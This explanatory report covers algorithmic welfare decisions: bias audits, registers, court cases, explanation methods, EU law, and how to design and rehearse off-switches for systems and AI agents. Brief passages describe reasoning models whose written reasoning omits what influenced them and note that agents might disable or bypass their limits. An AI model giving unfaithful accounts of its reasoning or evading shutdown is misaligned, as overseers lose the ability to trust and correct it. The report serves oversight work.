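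In February 2024 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions did its own analysis of a model that picks out requests for advances of Universal Credit, which are loans to people who cannot wait for their first payment. The department found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for differences by race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. The charity Public Law Project obtained a redacted copy of the analysis, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024.

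A statistically significant difference is one that chance alone is unlikely to explain, but it could still be small. An outsider cannot judge how much harm each gap does without knowing its size. The department said that continued use of the model was reasonable and proportionate, partly because a person always makes the final decision. That person may prevent a wrong refusal, but cannot undo the delay for a claimant whom the model wrongly selected after she asked for an advance because she had no money. An agency that tests its own model should publish the size of the gaps and let someone independent repeat the analysis.

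### Public registers and what they leave out

Outsiders can ask for such figures only if they know that a system exists. The Dutch national register provides descriptions of government algorithms to citizens, their advocates, journalists and regulators. Vought requires most US federal agencies to list their uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list. According to the European Commission, Article 26(8) of the AI Act requires public authorities to comply with registration duties and bars them from using a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database.

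An accurate register entry can still give a claimant's lawyer very little information. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined the entry for Avola, a program based on written rules that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city assess welfare claims. The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two ombudsman staff and two people from civil society organisations, using interviews and workshops in which participants mapped the system and marked what was missing.

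The entry listed the data sources, the laws Avola applies, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. It also recorded that the city had completed assessments of privacy and fundamental rights, but not what they found or who took part. Participants could not tell whether the assessments applied to the current version of the software, or how the city would handle a complaint in practice. One ombudsman employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

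The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations, but some answers were weak. When the form asked which error measures the city used, the city answered that errors are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The document mentioned "legal tests" before launch but did not describe them. De Troya and colleagues point out that a city that does not track errors may handle each complaint separately and never notice a fault that the complaints share. They did not report seeing this happen, and a study of eight participants in one city cannot show how common such gaps are.

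Registers may still be useful inside government. Earlier research cited in the study found that filling in the entries prompts organisations to take stock of their algorithms and identify the risks. Their audience outside government is less clear. Rotterdam's audit office concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. De Troya and colleagues suggest paying more attention to ombudsmen, journalists, researchers and civil society organisations, who can use technical detail on behalf of claimants.

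For those readers, the invented office could publish the current version number, the dates and results of the last replay and the last audit, the error rate for each group, and the number of complaints that led to a correction. It could also link to the full assessments, with security details removed. Most of this would take little extra work, because the office already needs the figures to manage the system. An ombudsman could then see, for example, that the latest audit covered version 3.1 while claimants were receiving decisions from version 3.2.

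## Explaining a decision to officials and to the person affected

An office can keep a complete record of a decision and still explain it badly, because the people who need the explanation use it for different purposes. An official must decide whether to follow the system's proposal. The claimant must work out whether the decision is wrong and what evidence would prove it. A court must check whether the office applied the right rule to facts it had good reason to believe.

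One document rarely serves officials, claimants and judges alike. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because her March earnings of $1,900 exceeded a limit of $1,500. The official needs to know where the $1,900 figure came from and how reliable that source has been. The claimant needs the figure, the month, the employer's name and the limit, so that she can look for a payslip that contradicts them. A judge may also want the program's code, earlier versions of the rules and the results for other claimants, which would not help most claimants.

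### Home-care cuts in Idaho and Arkansas

In 2011 and 2012, people in Idaho began calling the American Civil Liberties Union because the state had cut their home-care budgets and they did not know why. Larkin Seiler, who has cerebral palsy, saw his budget fall from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. Brown and colleagues report that the cuts came from a formula in an Excel spreadsheet, which the state refused to share. The resulting lawsuit became a class action for more than 4,000 people.

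The lawsuit revealed that the state had started with 3,512 people's records and built the formula from only the 733 it considered complete and reliable. Assessors also copied data from about 17 pages into the tool by hand. In 2016 the judge found the results so unreliable that they violated due process. The state had to give reasons for each cut, including the assessor's scores and which parts of the person's life the assessor had observed. It also had to provide each person with someone suitable to help challenge a cut.

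The judge did not require the notices to mention the budget tool. A notice that omits it still lets a person dispute wrong scores, but gives her nothing to dispute if her scores are accurate and the formula is bad. The worst faults in Idaho were in the formula, and they came to light only because lawyers and a court examined it.

In Arkansas, once the allocation tool set the hours of care, the nurses who assessed people could not give their own reasons for a cut. A federal judge ordered notices "as specific as reasonably practicable" that cited the assessment, the person's category and the algorithm. The judge did not require a general explanation of the algorithm, and accepted that the state had disclosed it during the lawsuit. Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), in The Verge, describes two errors that came out in the litigation. A contractor had used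 a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes, and the program handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people.

In a separate suit by Bradley Ledgerwood and others, the court stopped the state from using the tool because the state had not mentioned the change of method when it proposed the new rule. Four days later the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the tool, and the court blocked that too. Thousands of people kept their hours in the meantime.

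### A trace of the rules

For a system that follows written rules, the most direct explanation is a trace, which lets an official follow every step by listing each rule the program applied, the data it used and the result. In the example, the trace would show that the program took March earnings of $1,900 from the employer's file, compared them with the $1,500 limit and proposed termination.

A trace of a MiDAS case would have been just as clear, but the false weekly figure would have looked like a fact unless the trace included the step that averaged the wages. A trace also cannot show that a rule is missing, such as a legal exemption for back pay that the programmers forgot to include.

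The trace can be wrong if a separate program produces it and nobody updates that program when the rules change. A claimant who receives a trace of 200 steps may miss the one that matters, so the office should send her the steps that decided the outcome and keep the rest for anyone who asks.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose the invented office also uses a small score to choose claims for checks. A claim receives 0.5 for an income mismatch (wages in the claimant's reports that differ from an employer's file), 0.3 for each change of address and 0.02 for each day a report is late. The system flags any claim that reaches 1.0. One claimant has a mismatch, has moved once and has 15 late days:

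0.5 + 0.3 + (15 × 0.02) = 1.1

Because the score is a sum, the office can explain it with reason codes, which are standard phrases for the features that added the most. American lenders have long used them when they refuse credit. Here they would be "income mismatch", "change of address" and "late reports". Their order depends on what the office compares her with. Suppose a typical claimant scores 0.15:

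| Feature | Her points | Typical claimant's points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income mismatch | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Change of address | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Late reports | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Total | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

Her move and her late reports contribute equally to the total, but her late reports stand out slightly more when compared with other people's. If the letter had room for only two reasons, the choice between these two ways of ranking them would determine whether she learned that her move had counted against her.

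The reason codes explain the score exactly, but they don't show whether the income data were right. If the office misread the employer's file and there was no mismatch, her score should have been 0.6 and the system should not have flagged her. The reason codes would still correctly explain the score of 1.1 that she received. To find the error, she or the official needs both wage figures and their sources.

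The codes also do not justify the weights, which may partly reflect where past investigators looked most often. Moving house and reporting late may have no bearing on whether someone qualifies for the benefit. The score can explain why the office opened her file, but if the office then stops her payments, it has to give a fact and a legal rule that justify stopping them.

### Shapley values

Many learned models do not add up their features so simply. A move might matter only when there is also an income mismatch. Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the gains of a group among its members, share out the score in such cases. The software starts from a reference score and switches the features to the claimant's own values one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so it averages over all possible orders. For feature *i*:

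φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set *S* of features without *i*. *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* have the claimant's values. The first bracket is the share of orders of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*, and the second is the change in score that feature *i* makes when added to *S*. The values always add up to the difference between the claimant's score and the reference score.

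In the additive example, order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the last column of the table. If the model adds another 0.2 when a mismatch and a move occur together, her score rises to 1.3. Measured against someone with none of the three features, her Shapley values are then 0.6 for the mismatch, 0.4 for the move and 0.3 for the late reports, because the method splits the extra 0.2 equally between the mismatch and the move. But if she had not moved, her score would have dropped by 0.5 rather than 0.4, so an official who reads a Shapley value as the effect of removing a feature will get the wrong answer.

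The answer also depends on whether the office explains the score or the flag. In the original example, removing any one feature would bring her score below 1.0, so the method assigns each feature an equal third of the flag. The mismatch contributes the most to her score, but no more to the flag than her late reports do. Both results are correct, so the office should state which one it is explaining.

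When a model has many features, the software can't try every set of them, so it usually estimates the values from a sample. It may also try combinations that no real person has, such as a full-time wage with no employer, and the model's output for these can distort the result. If two features carry nearly the same information, each may receive half the credit and neither may look important. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a developer could use the artificial combinations to hide discrimination. They built models that discriminated by race on real records but not on the made-up records that two popular explanation tools use. An auditor who suspects this needs access to the model as well as its explanations.

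### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual describes a change that would have led to a different result. In the example, the case would not have been flagged with fewer than 10 late days, because nine give a score of 0.98. A counterfactual is easier to understand than a list of weights, and the office can check it by running the changed case through the system.

A decision usually has several counterfactuals. The claimant would also have avoided the flag if she had not moved, or if her wages had matched the employer's file. Software often picks the smallest change, or one the person could make, which here might be reporting on time. But if the mismatch came from a misread file, that advice would lead her to change her own habits when the office had made the error. The explanation should list each change that would have reversed the result on its own, along with the data behind it.

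Counterfactuals can also become false promises. The office may change the threshold before her next report, or she may report on time but move again. A change that would alter the model's result may also make no legal difference. An office should therefore write "with nine late days and everything else the same, this check would not have selected your claim", without suggesting that her future claims won't be selected.

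### Text written by a language model

An office can reasonably use a language model to put any of these explanations into plain sentences if it supplies the figures and someone checks the result against the record. Asking a model why it recommended a termination is much riskier, because its answer may leave out what influenced the recommendation.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning includes what influenced its answer. They added hints about the answer to questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25% of these cases and in DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a benefits case, a caseworker's note calling the claimant "difficult" could similarly affect a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. The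 two models tested date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better, but an office would have to test that on its own cases.

The Dutch data protection authority takes the same view in draft guidance. Its example, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), is a model that gives 3 as the square root of 9 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9. This justifies the answer but does not describe how the model reached it. A justification can still help an official, who can check that 3 times 3 is 9. She should treat it as an argument to verify, and the office should not send it to the claimant as the reason for a past decision.

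### What European law requires

An Austrian dispute over a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month led to the leading European ruling on explanation. The operator refused the customer because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too low. The agency told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it disclosed suggested her credit was good. An expert for the Austrian court thought she should receive the data, the formula, the value she got for each factor and the ranges that led to the same value. The expert also thought she should receive a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check hers.

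In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and organisations must explain even complicated systems. The Austrian court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

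The ruling separates this explanation from the right to see one's data and check that they are correct, which comes from another part of the same GDPR article. The claimant with the score of 1.1 might therefore receive an adequate explanation about late days but not see the misread wage file unless she also asked for her data. An office can avoid this by sending the explanation and the data together.

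The agency had relied on trade secrecy. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the case, explains that an organisation must give information it claims is a trade secret to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically refuse access in every case that involves a trade secret. The right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, though after *SCHUFA* a score can itself count as one.

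Article 86 of the EU AI Act goes further in that a caseworker's involvement does not remove the right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" the output of most high-risk systems in Annex III (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The person affected can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right.

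It is uncertain when claimants can use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main high-risk duties, does not list Article 86 among the delayed provisions. But it did delay the rules that classify a system as high-risk, until December 2027 for Annex III. An agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, and that older systems for public authorities have until August 2030. A claimant could reply that legislators would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it. The agency's argument seems somewhat stronger because the right depends on the classification, but a court would have to decide.

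In Decision No. 2018-765 DC, of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let public bodies base individual decisions solely on an algorithm, under certain conditions. The body must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. If it cannot do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision solely on the algorithm. The Council also ruled that such a decision may not be based solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and validation.

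This still allows machine learning. The invented office could train a model on old claims, test it, approve it as version 3.2 and leave it unchanged until the next approval. It could not let the model retrain itself every night and use the result to stop payments the next morning. Even with a fixed model, the office might fail its duty to explain decisions in detail if the model was too complex for anyone to understand.

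The Dutch authority applies similar reasoning in its draft guidance of 21 April 2026. It divides models into three groups: those people can follow directly, such as small decision trees; those that techniques such as Shapley values or counterfactuals can make clearer; and opaque models, for which it knows of no adequate technique. An organisation must work out whether it can explain a model before using it for automated decisions. The draft also cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. This standard would keep many powerful models out of solely automated decisions. That seems right for decisions to stop someone's income, though an office could still use such a model to suggest files for a caseworker to assess.

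Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) describes two kinds of explanation. The general explanation, usually given before any decision, covers the types of data used and their overall weights. The specific explanation, given on request, covers the person's own data, the weights in their case, intermediate results such as scores, and how these led to the outcome. The Dutch data protection authority suggests giving a short explanation first and making further detail available. It also cites an Amsterdam court that found words such as "may" and "possibly" too unclear for an explanation.

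A specific explanation can expose discrimination more plainly than any general description of the factors. In one case in the draft, a system refused a Finnish man's loan application, and he learned that it would have approved him if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

The consultation closed on 26 May 2026. That month the authority expected to publish its guidance "later this year", according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, but a final version does not seem to have appeared by early December. The authority already enforces the existing law, and in August it fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without informing the drivers well enough (Monterie, 2026, *AP legt Uber recordboete van 825 miljoen op*).

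### Whether explanations help people find errors

An explanation can meet these legal standards without helping anyone notice a mistake. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who saw the factors and weights of a simple model were better at predicting its output. But those who could see a model's factors and weights were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. An official who understands how a score is calculated could therefore still miss a case where it is wrong.

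Explanations generated by a language model can make people trust its answers too much. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked 308 people to answer difficult questions with a language model's help. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an answer even when the answer was no more accurate.

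Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues report a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five studies with 731 people, who mostly solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced blind acceptance when they made a hard task much easier to check. This fits the finding about sources and is another reason to link each figure to its payslip. A paragraph about why the system flagged a claim as suspicious does not make the claim easier to check.

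People may also trust a decision about them more if it is explained. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found this in survey experiments about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Greater trust is welcome when the decision is right, but a persuasive letter could discourage someone from appealing a wrong one. An office therefore shouldn't judge its letters by how satisfied readers are.

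None of these experiments tested benefits officials on their own case files, and tasks involving mazes and apartment prices are very different from a wage dispute.

### A test an agency can run

The invented office could give each of its 23 reviewers 20 past files, with the system's real outputs, in a test copy of the software. Ten files would include the explanation and ten would not, and each file should appear with it for some reviewers and without it for others. Staff would plant a data error in four files of each ten. Two of the errors would be in figures the explanation shows, such as a wage, and two in figures it leaves out, such as household size.

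For each file, the reviewer states the fact and rule behind the output, says whether any data are wrong, and names a change that would reverse the result. Staff compare the reasons with the stored record. They check the proposed change by entering it into the test system. The results might look like this:

| Task | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| States the right fact and rule | 200 of 230 (87%) | 110 of 230 (48%) |
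| Names a change that reverses the result | 180 of 230 (78%) | 70 of 230 (30%) |
| Finds an error in a figure the explanation displays | 38 of 46 (83%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| Finds an error in a figure it leaves out | 13 of 46 (28%) | 16 of 46 (35%) |
| Objects to data in a file with no error | 7 of 138 (5%) | 6 of 138 (4%) |

This explanation would be worth keeping, because it more than doubles the share of displayed errors that reviewers find and causes few false alarms. It does not help them find errors elsewhere in the file. The gap between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the office should add household size to the screen and test again. If reviewers had stated the reasons well but found no more errors than before, they would have understood the explanation, but it would not have improved their review. The whole exercise would take about 153 hours at 20 minutes a file.

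Officials cannot stand in for claimants when an agency tests its explanations. Landau and colleagues recommend that a notice give people enough detail to understand how the agency decided and what they must present to contest the decision. They also recommend that agencies involve people with disabilities or limited English in design and testing. The office could give sample letters to people who have claimed benefits and ask them what they think happened, whether the figures match the payslips supplied, and what they would send to challenge the decision. It should also give a benefits lawyer the full record of several cases, including one in which the system applied a rule that misstates the law. If the lawyer cannot find the unlawful rule from that record, a court would probably struggle too.

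## Designing and rehearsing the off-switch

When a lawyer, auditor or reviewer finds that a system applies an unlawful rule, someone has to stop it from applying that rule to the next claimant. Often the office can turn off just part of the system, but a manager who thinks the only choice is to turn everything off and leave thousands of people waiting will probably hesitate.

### Five levels of stopping

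The invented office could assign the levels like this:

| Level | Who may order it | How fast | Evidence that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside one output | Any reviewer | At once | One fact in the file that she doubts |
| Pause one function, such as the wage check | The manager on duty | Within an hour | The same error in several files |
| Return to an earlier version | The manager who owns the system | Within a day | Errors that began with the new version, and recent cases that the old one handles correctly |
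| Suspend the whole system | The head of operations or a named deputy | Within an hour, and before the next termination takes effect | A credible sign of serious harm, even if nobody yet knows its cause or extent |
| Withdraw it for good | The head of the agency | Within weeks, with the system already suspended | Tests or an audit showing that the office cannot repair it at a reasonable cost |

Every step short of withdrawal is fairly easy to reverse, so the office can act on incomplete evidence. It can also estimate how many false alarms a trigger would cause. Suppose 200 employers each account for 40 of the 8,000 monthly proposals, and reviewers normally overturn about 4%, or one or two of each employer's 40. If six overturned proposals were enough to pause an employer's wage file, chance alone would cause roughly one pause a month across the office. That is manageable, because staff would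 have to decide at most 40 cases by hand. The same trigger would be far too sensitive for suspending the whole system.

Pausing a function can have side effects. In the score worked out earlier, an income mismatch adds 0.5 points, and the system flags any claim that reaches 1.0. If the wage check is off and the software treats the missing result as "no mismatch", the claimant who scored 1.1 drops to 0.6 and is no longer flagged. If it treats the missing result as a mismatch, every claim gets the 0.5. The office should find out which happens before it needs to pause the check.

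Reverting to an earlier version can also cause errors. If the income limit rose in January, going back to December's version would restore the old limit and wrongly end benefits for people who qualify only under the new one. Staff should run the old version on recent cases before relying on it.

Some faults will appear at night, when nobody is there to order a shutdown. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) advises agencies to set up automatic rollback for critical failures they have defined in advance, and to leave other failures to people. The invented office could set its software to suspend itself if a day's proposals reached 800, more than double the usual number.

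The Governance Institute of Australia, discussing a proposed American "AI kill switch" law, argues that such a switch should be a last resort. That is reasonable for shutting down a whole benefits system, but not for pausing one employer's wage file, because small faults will grow if staff treat every stop as a last resort.

### What the rules require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. This must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act does not define a safe state. A robot arm may be safe when it stands still, but a benefits system that halts halfway through a payment run may have paid only half the claimants. For the invented office, a safe state could mean that payments already due still go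 out, no new termination takes effect, and every unfinished case returns to a queue with a note of the step it had reached.

The provider can build the stop into the system or identify a measure for the deployer to carry out. An office should ask which it is getting before it signs the contract.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider, even without proof, that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. But the definition of risk, to which the European Commission's *Article 79* refers, comes from EU product law and covers only harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. Once an office's own tests show that reviewers miss half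 of the system's 480 wrong proposals a month, it could hardly keep arguing that those errors are acceptable because reviewers catch them.

According to the European Commission, Article 26(2) requires that the people assigned to oversight have the authority and support they need. An office would have trouble showing that it complies if its overseers had to wait for a committee before interrupting the system.

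An office can also lose its system without deciding to stop it. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to believe its system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. A market surveillance authority that finds a breach can require a correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most. The European Commission's *Article 82* also lets the authority require action on a system that complies but still presents a risk. A deployer therefore needs a fallback that can start at short notice, even if its own managers would never order a stop.

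In the United States, Vought's memorandum requires agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use of AI that does not comply with the minimum practices. The duty applies to the AI functionality rather than the whole information system, so an agency can turn off a risk score and keep running the software that pays people. The memorandum does not explain what "safely" involves. It also requires a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". An agency that has never had a fail-safe might cite that wording as a reason not to add one.

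The waiver for practices that would obstruct critical operations creates a similar problem. An agency that has let its manual capacity disappear could cite its dependence on the system as a reason to keep running it without the required safeguards.

The standard in the New Zealand Gazette does not require the ministry to stop a faulty system. If monitoring finds a problem, the ministry must either correct it as soon as practicable, with the "Business Owner" accepting all the risks until then, or add substantial human involvement. Naming one accountable person is useful, but claimants would lose money while that person accepted the risk. Adding people may not fix the problem either, since Michigan's investigators also made many false fraud findings.

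The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2023, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign these responsibilities and make sure the people who hold them understand them. This wording might not cover a system like MiDAS, which did what its makers intended.

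Australia's standard is the most detailed of these. Agencies must define how "authorised internal users" can intervene in time, override a decision or take over the system. They must also build in manual override and safe disengagement, and ensure operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Rollback to an earlier version is recommended but not required.

| Rule | What it requires | Who holds the authority | Does it require a rehearsal? |
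|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Ability to interrupt the system; suspension if it may present a risk | The people assigned to oversight, who must have the necessary authority | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Safe discontinuation of non-compliant high-impact AI; a fail-safe when practicable | The agency | No |
| New Zealand's standard | Correction of the fault or substantial human involvement | The Business Owner accepts the risk | No, but a compliance review at least every three years |
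| US risk framework | Mechanisms to deactivate a system | Whoever the organisation assigns | No |
| Australia's standard | Override, takeover and safe disengagement | Authorised internal users | In part: tests of the controls and of continuity plans |

The Australian tests are the closest to a rehearsal. Controllability testing checks whether people can control the system, and agencies must also test their plans for keeping critical systems running during a disruption. An agency could probably pass both without its caseworkers deciding a single case by hand.

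### Who gets paid while the system is off

An office may be able to turn off its system in seconds, but cases will keep arriving. Suppose the invented office suspends its system for a month, while employers' files and claimants' reports still raise questions about 8,000 claims. Its 23 reviewers have a total of 2,760 hours. They need an hour to decide a case by hand, compared with 20 minutes to review the system's proposal, because they have to collect the wage records, apply the rules and calculate the amount themselves. They can decide 2,760 cases that month, which leaves 5,240 waiting.

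Assume that 6% of the people waiting still qualify for their payments, the same share as among the system's proposals, and that the average payment is $900 a month (slightly more than the $200 a week used earlier). If payments continue, the office pays about $4.4 million to people who are no longer entitled:

5,240 × 0.94 × $900 ≈ $4.4 million

If payments stop, about 314 people wrongly lose their income:

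5,240 × 0.06 ≈ 314

The argument for stopping is mainly financial. Continuing costs about $14,100 in wrong payments for each household it protects from a $900 loss. Costs also rise quickly during a long suspension. If another 8,000 cases arrive in each of the next two months, 15,720 will be waiting by the end of the third month, and the office will have paid about $26.6 million to people who do not qualify.

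But a family that misses a month's rent can lose its home, and repaying the $900 later will not undo that. Nobody can tell in advance which 314 people are affected. The office suspended the system because it doubted the system's decisions. If it then stopped 5,240 payments that nobody had looked at, it would be making those decisions with no check at all.

The 6% may also be too low. If the office suspended the system because a misread wage file had raised the share of wrong cases to 20%, stopping payments would wrongly cut off 1,048 people. For people who already receive a benefit, continuing to pay seems the better default, at least for the first month or two. Whoever controls the budget should agree to this, and to a limit, before anything goes wrong.

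The office can reduce the cost by deciding the simple cases first. Of the 8,000 cases, 5,000 depend on one figure and one limit. If these take half an hour each by hand and the 3,000 that need judgement take 110 minutes each, the average is still an hour. In the same 2,760 hours, the reviewers could then decide all 5,000 simple cases and about 140 of the others. Only about 2,860 people would still be waiting, and the monthly cost would fall to about $2.4 million. Claimants with harder cases would wait longest, but this does them little harm while their payments continue.

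The office also has to decide whether to reclaim the money. If it does, about 4,900 people could each owe $900 because of the office's own suspension. Writing off those debts may need a minister's approval or a change in the law, and either could take longer than the suspension.

Continuing existing payments does not help someone who applied last week and has not yet been paid. If the system also handles new claims, the office could make provisional payments to applicants once staff have confirmed who they are and that they have lost their jobs.

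### A rehearsal of a suspension

The invented office could begin with a test copy of the software and invented claimants:

1. An organiser puts 12 files with the same misread wage figure into the reviewers' test queue, and notes how long it takes for someone to report the pattern.
2. The manager on duty, who does not know what the fault is, asks for a suspension. The organiser announces that the head of operations is on a plane, to see whether the deputy knows that she can give the order. She gives it in writing, with the time.
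3. Staff submit a test termination and check that the payment system rejects it. They repeat this with every other system that receives decisions, such as those that print letters, record debts and intercept tax refunds.
4. Staff count the termination letters that are ready but not yet in the post, and ask the printing contractor to hold them. The office sends about 350 each working day, so a two-day delay at the printer means 700 letters.
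5. All 23 reviewers decide closed cases by hand for two hours, and staff compare the results with the right answers. If a case takes 90 minutes instead of an hour, the office could decide only 1,840 a month, and 6,160 would wait.
6. Managers work through restart conditions that they wrote beforehand. Someone must have found the cause, and the repaired version must handle both the faulty cases and a sample of ordinary ones correctly. One person can suspend the system, but two must approve its return.
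7. Staff search the records for every earlier decision that used the misread file. They draw up a list of the people affected, with the payments to restore and the letters to correct.

The office should also plan to release the backlog gradually after the restart. If 5,240 old cases joined the next month's 8,000 as soon as the system returned, reviewers would have 12.5 minutes for each case instead of 20 and would probably miss more errors.

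The last step matters because stopping a system does not undo its past decisions. In Michigan, the old fraud findings stayed in force after the system was switched off.

A test copy cannot reveal a connection that everyone has forgotten, such as a nightly file that an old program still sends to the tax authority. Once staff can complete the exercise reliably, the office should suspend the real system for an hour or two on a quiet day, while payments continue. Half a day of exercises for all 23 reviewers takes about 92 staff hours, or 3% of a month's casework.

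### How an off-switch fails

Reviewers can lose the skills the fallback depends on. Someone who joined after the system's launch may never have calculated a benefit from payslips, and longer-serving reviewers may be out of practice. Having each reviewer decide five cases a month without the system would take about 115 hours, or 4% of their time. Comparing their decisions with the system's proposals would also help the office find errors.

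If only the supplier's engineers can turn the system off, the office has to reach and persuade them, perhaps at a weekend. The contract should let the office stop the system without the supplier's agreement. The office should also have its own switch in the payment system, so that it can refuse all terminations whatever the supplier's software does.

A supplier's AI model can also become unavailable while the office still needs it. The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, “hollowed out” firms* reported that in June 2026 the US government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from customers worldwide. Access returned in less than three weeks, but that is a long time for a benefits office whose letters or case summaries depend on one of those models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called the ability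 to switch to another model a test of an organisation's control. A second model is only useful to a benefits office if staff have already tested it on their own cases.

Other agencies may already have acted on a decision before the system is turned off. A termination of benefits can lead a housing office to end rent support, a school to charge for meals or a tax authority to keep a refund. Turning off the benefits system does not reverse these actions. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor for unintended consequences, which typically includes tracing how a system's outputs are used. It also requires them to identify dependencies before they retire a system. The invented office should keep a list of these dependencies from the first day and agree with each recipient on a recall message that states which decision is being recalled and what to undo. In a rehearsal, it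 could send recalls for invented claimants and count how many recipients confirm that they have undone their actions.

Finally, the person with authority to stop the system may not use it. A manager whose bonus depends on clearing cases, or who saw the last person to stop the system punished for it, has good reason to wait for more evidence. The agency can help by promising in writing not to penalize anyone for a stop that later proves unnecessary, and by publishing how often it has used each level of the off-switch.

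### Stopping an AI agent mid-task

An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out steps, often by operating other programs. In a benefits office, an agent might collect payslips, write to an employer, recalculate an award, change the claimant's record and send the decision letter. At six seconds a case, it would finish 600 cases in the hour the invented office allows for suspending it, so the authorised person needs a way to stop it within seconds.

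Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argues that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". Engineers cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or settings, as they can trace ordinary software's behaviour to a particular piece of code. An organisation also remains responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the supplier gives. Nadella therefore wants organisations to treat models as they treat powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence without being malicious. The off-switch should sit outside the model, in line with a 1970s security principle that software should have no way to disable or bypass the limits on what it may do.

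Microsoft sells both AI models and tools for controlling them, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the argument is still a good one for benefits. "Always" is stricter than the AI Act's "as appropriate and proportionate" or Vought's "when practicable". An exception might make sense for a safety device that must act within a fraction of a second, but not for a benefits agent, because claimants lose very little if it pauses for an hour while their payments continue.

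In the invented office, the switch could cancel the agent's access to the payment, letter and record systems. Staff should confirm that the agent has stopped by checking those systems' logs, not by asking the agent.

Stopping an agent mid-task can leave a case half finished. If the agent has ended a claimant's payments but not yet sent the letter, she loses her income without knowing why or how to appeal. To prevent this, the office can have the agent start with steps that are easy to reverse, such as collecting records and calculating the award, and then wait for a caseworker before it changes a payment or sends a letter. The agent should also log each completed step so that a person can finish or undo the task.

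Australia added rules for AI agents to its technical standard in June 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency requires government agencies to make a person accountable for what agents do and to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions. They must also set minimum technical requirements for "kill switches" and link the switches to operational controls. The new tests for agents include whether they choose the right tool and stay within their permissions, but the standard lists no new test of the kill switch itself. Agencies should therefore test the switch as part of the main standard's controllability testing, which still applies.

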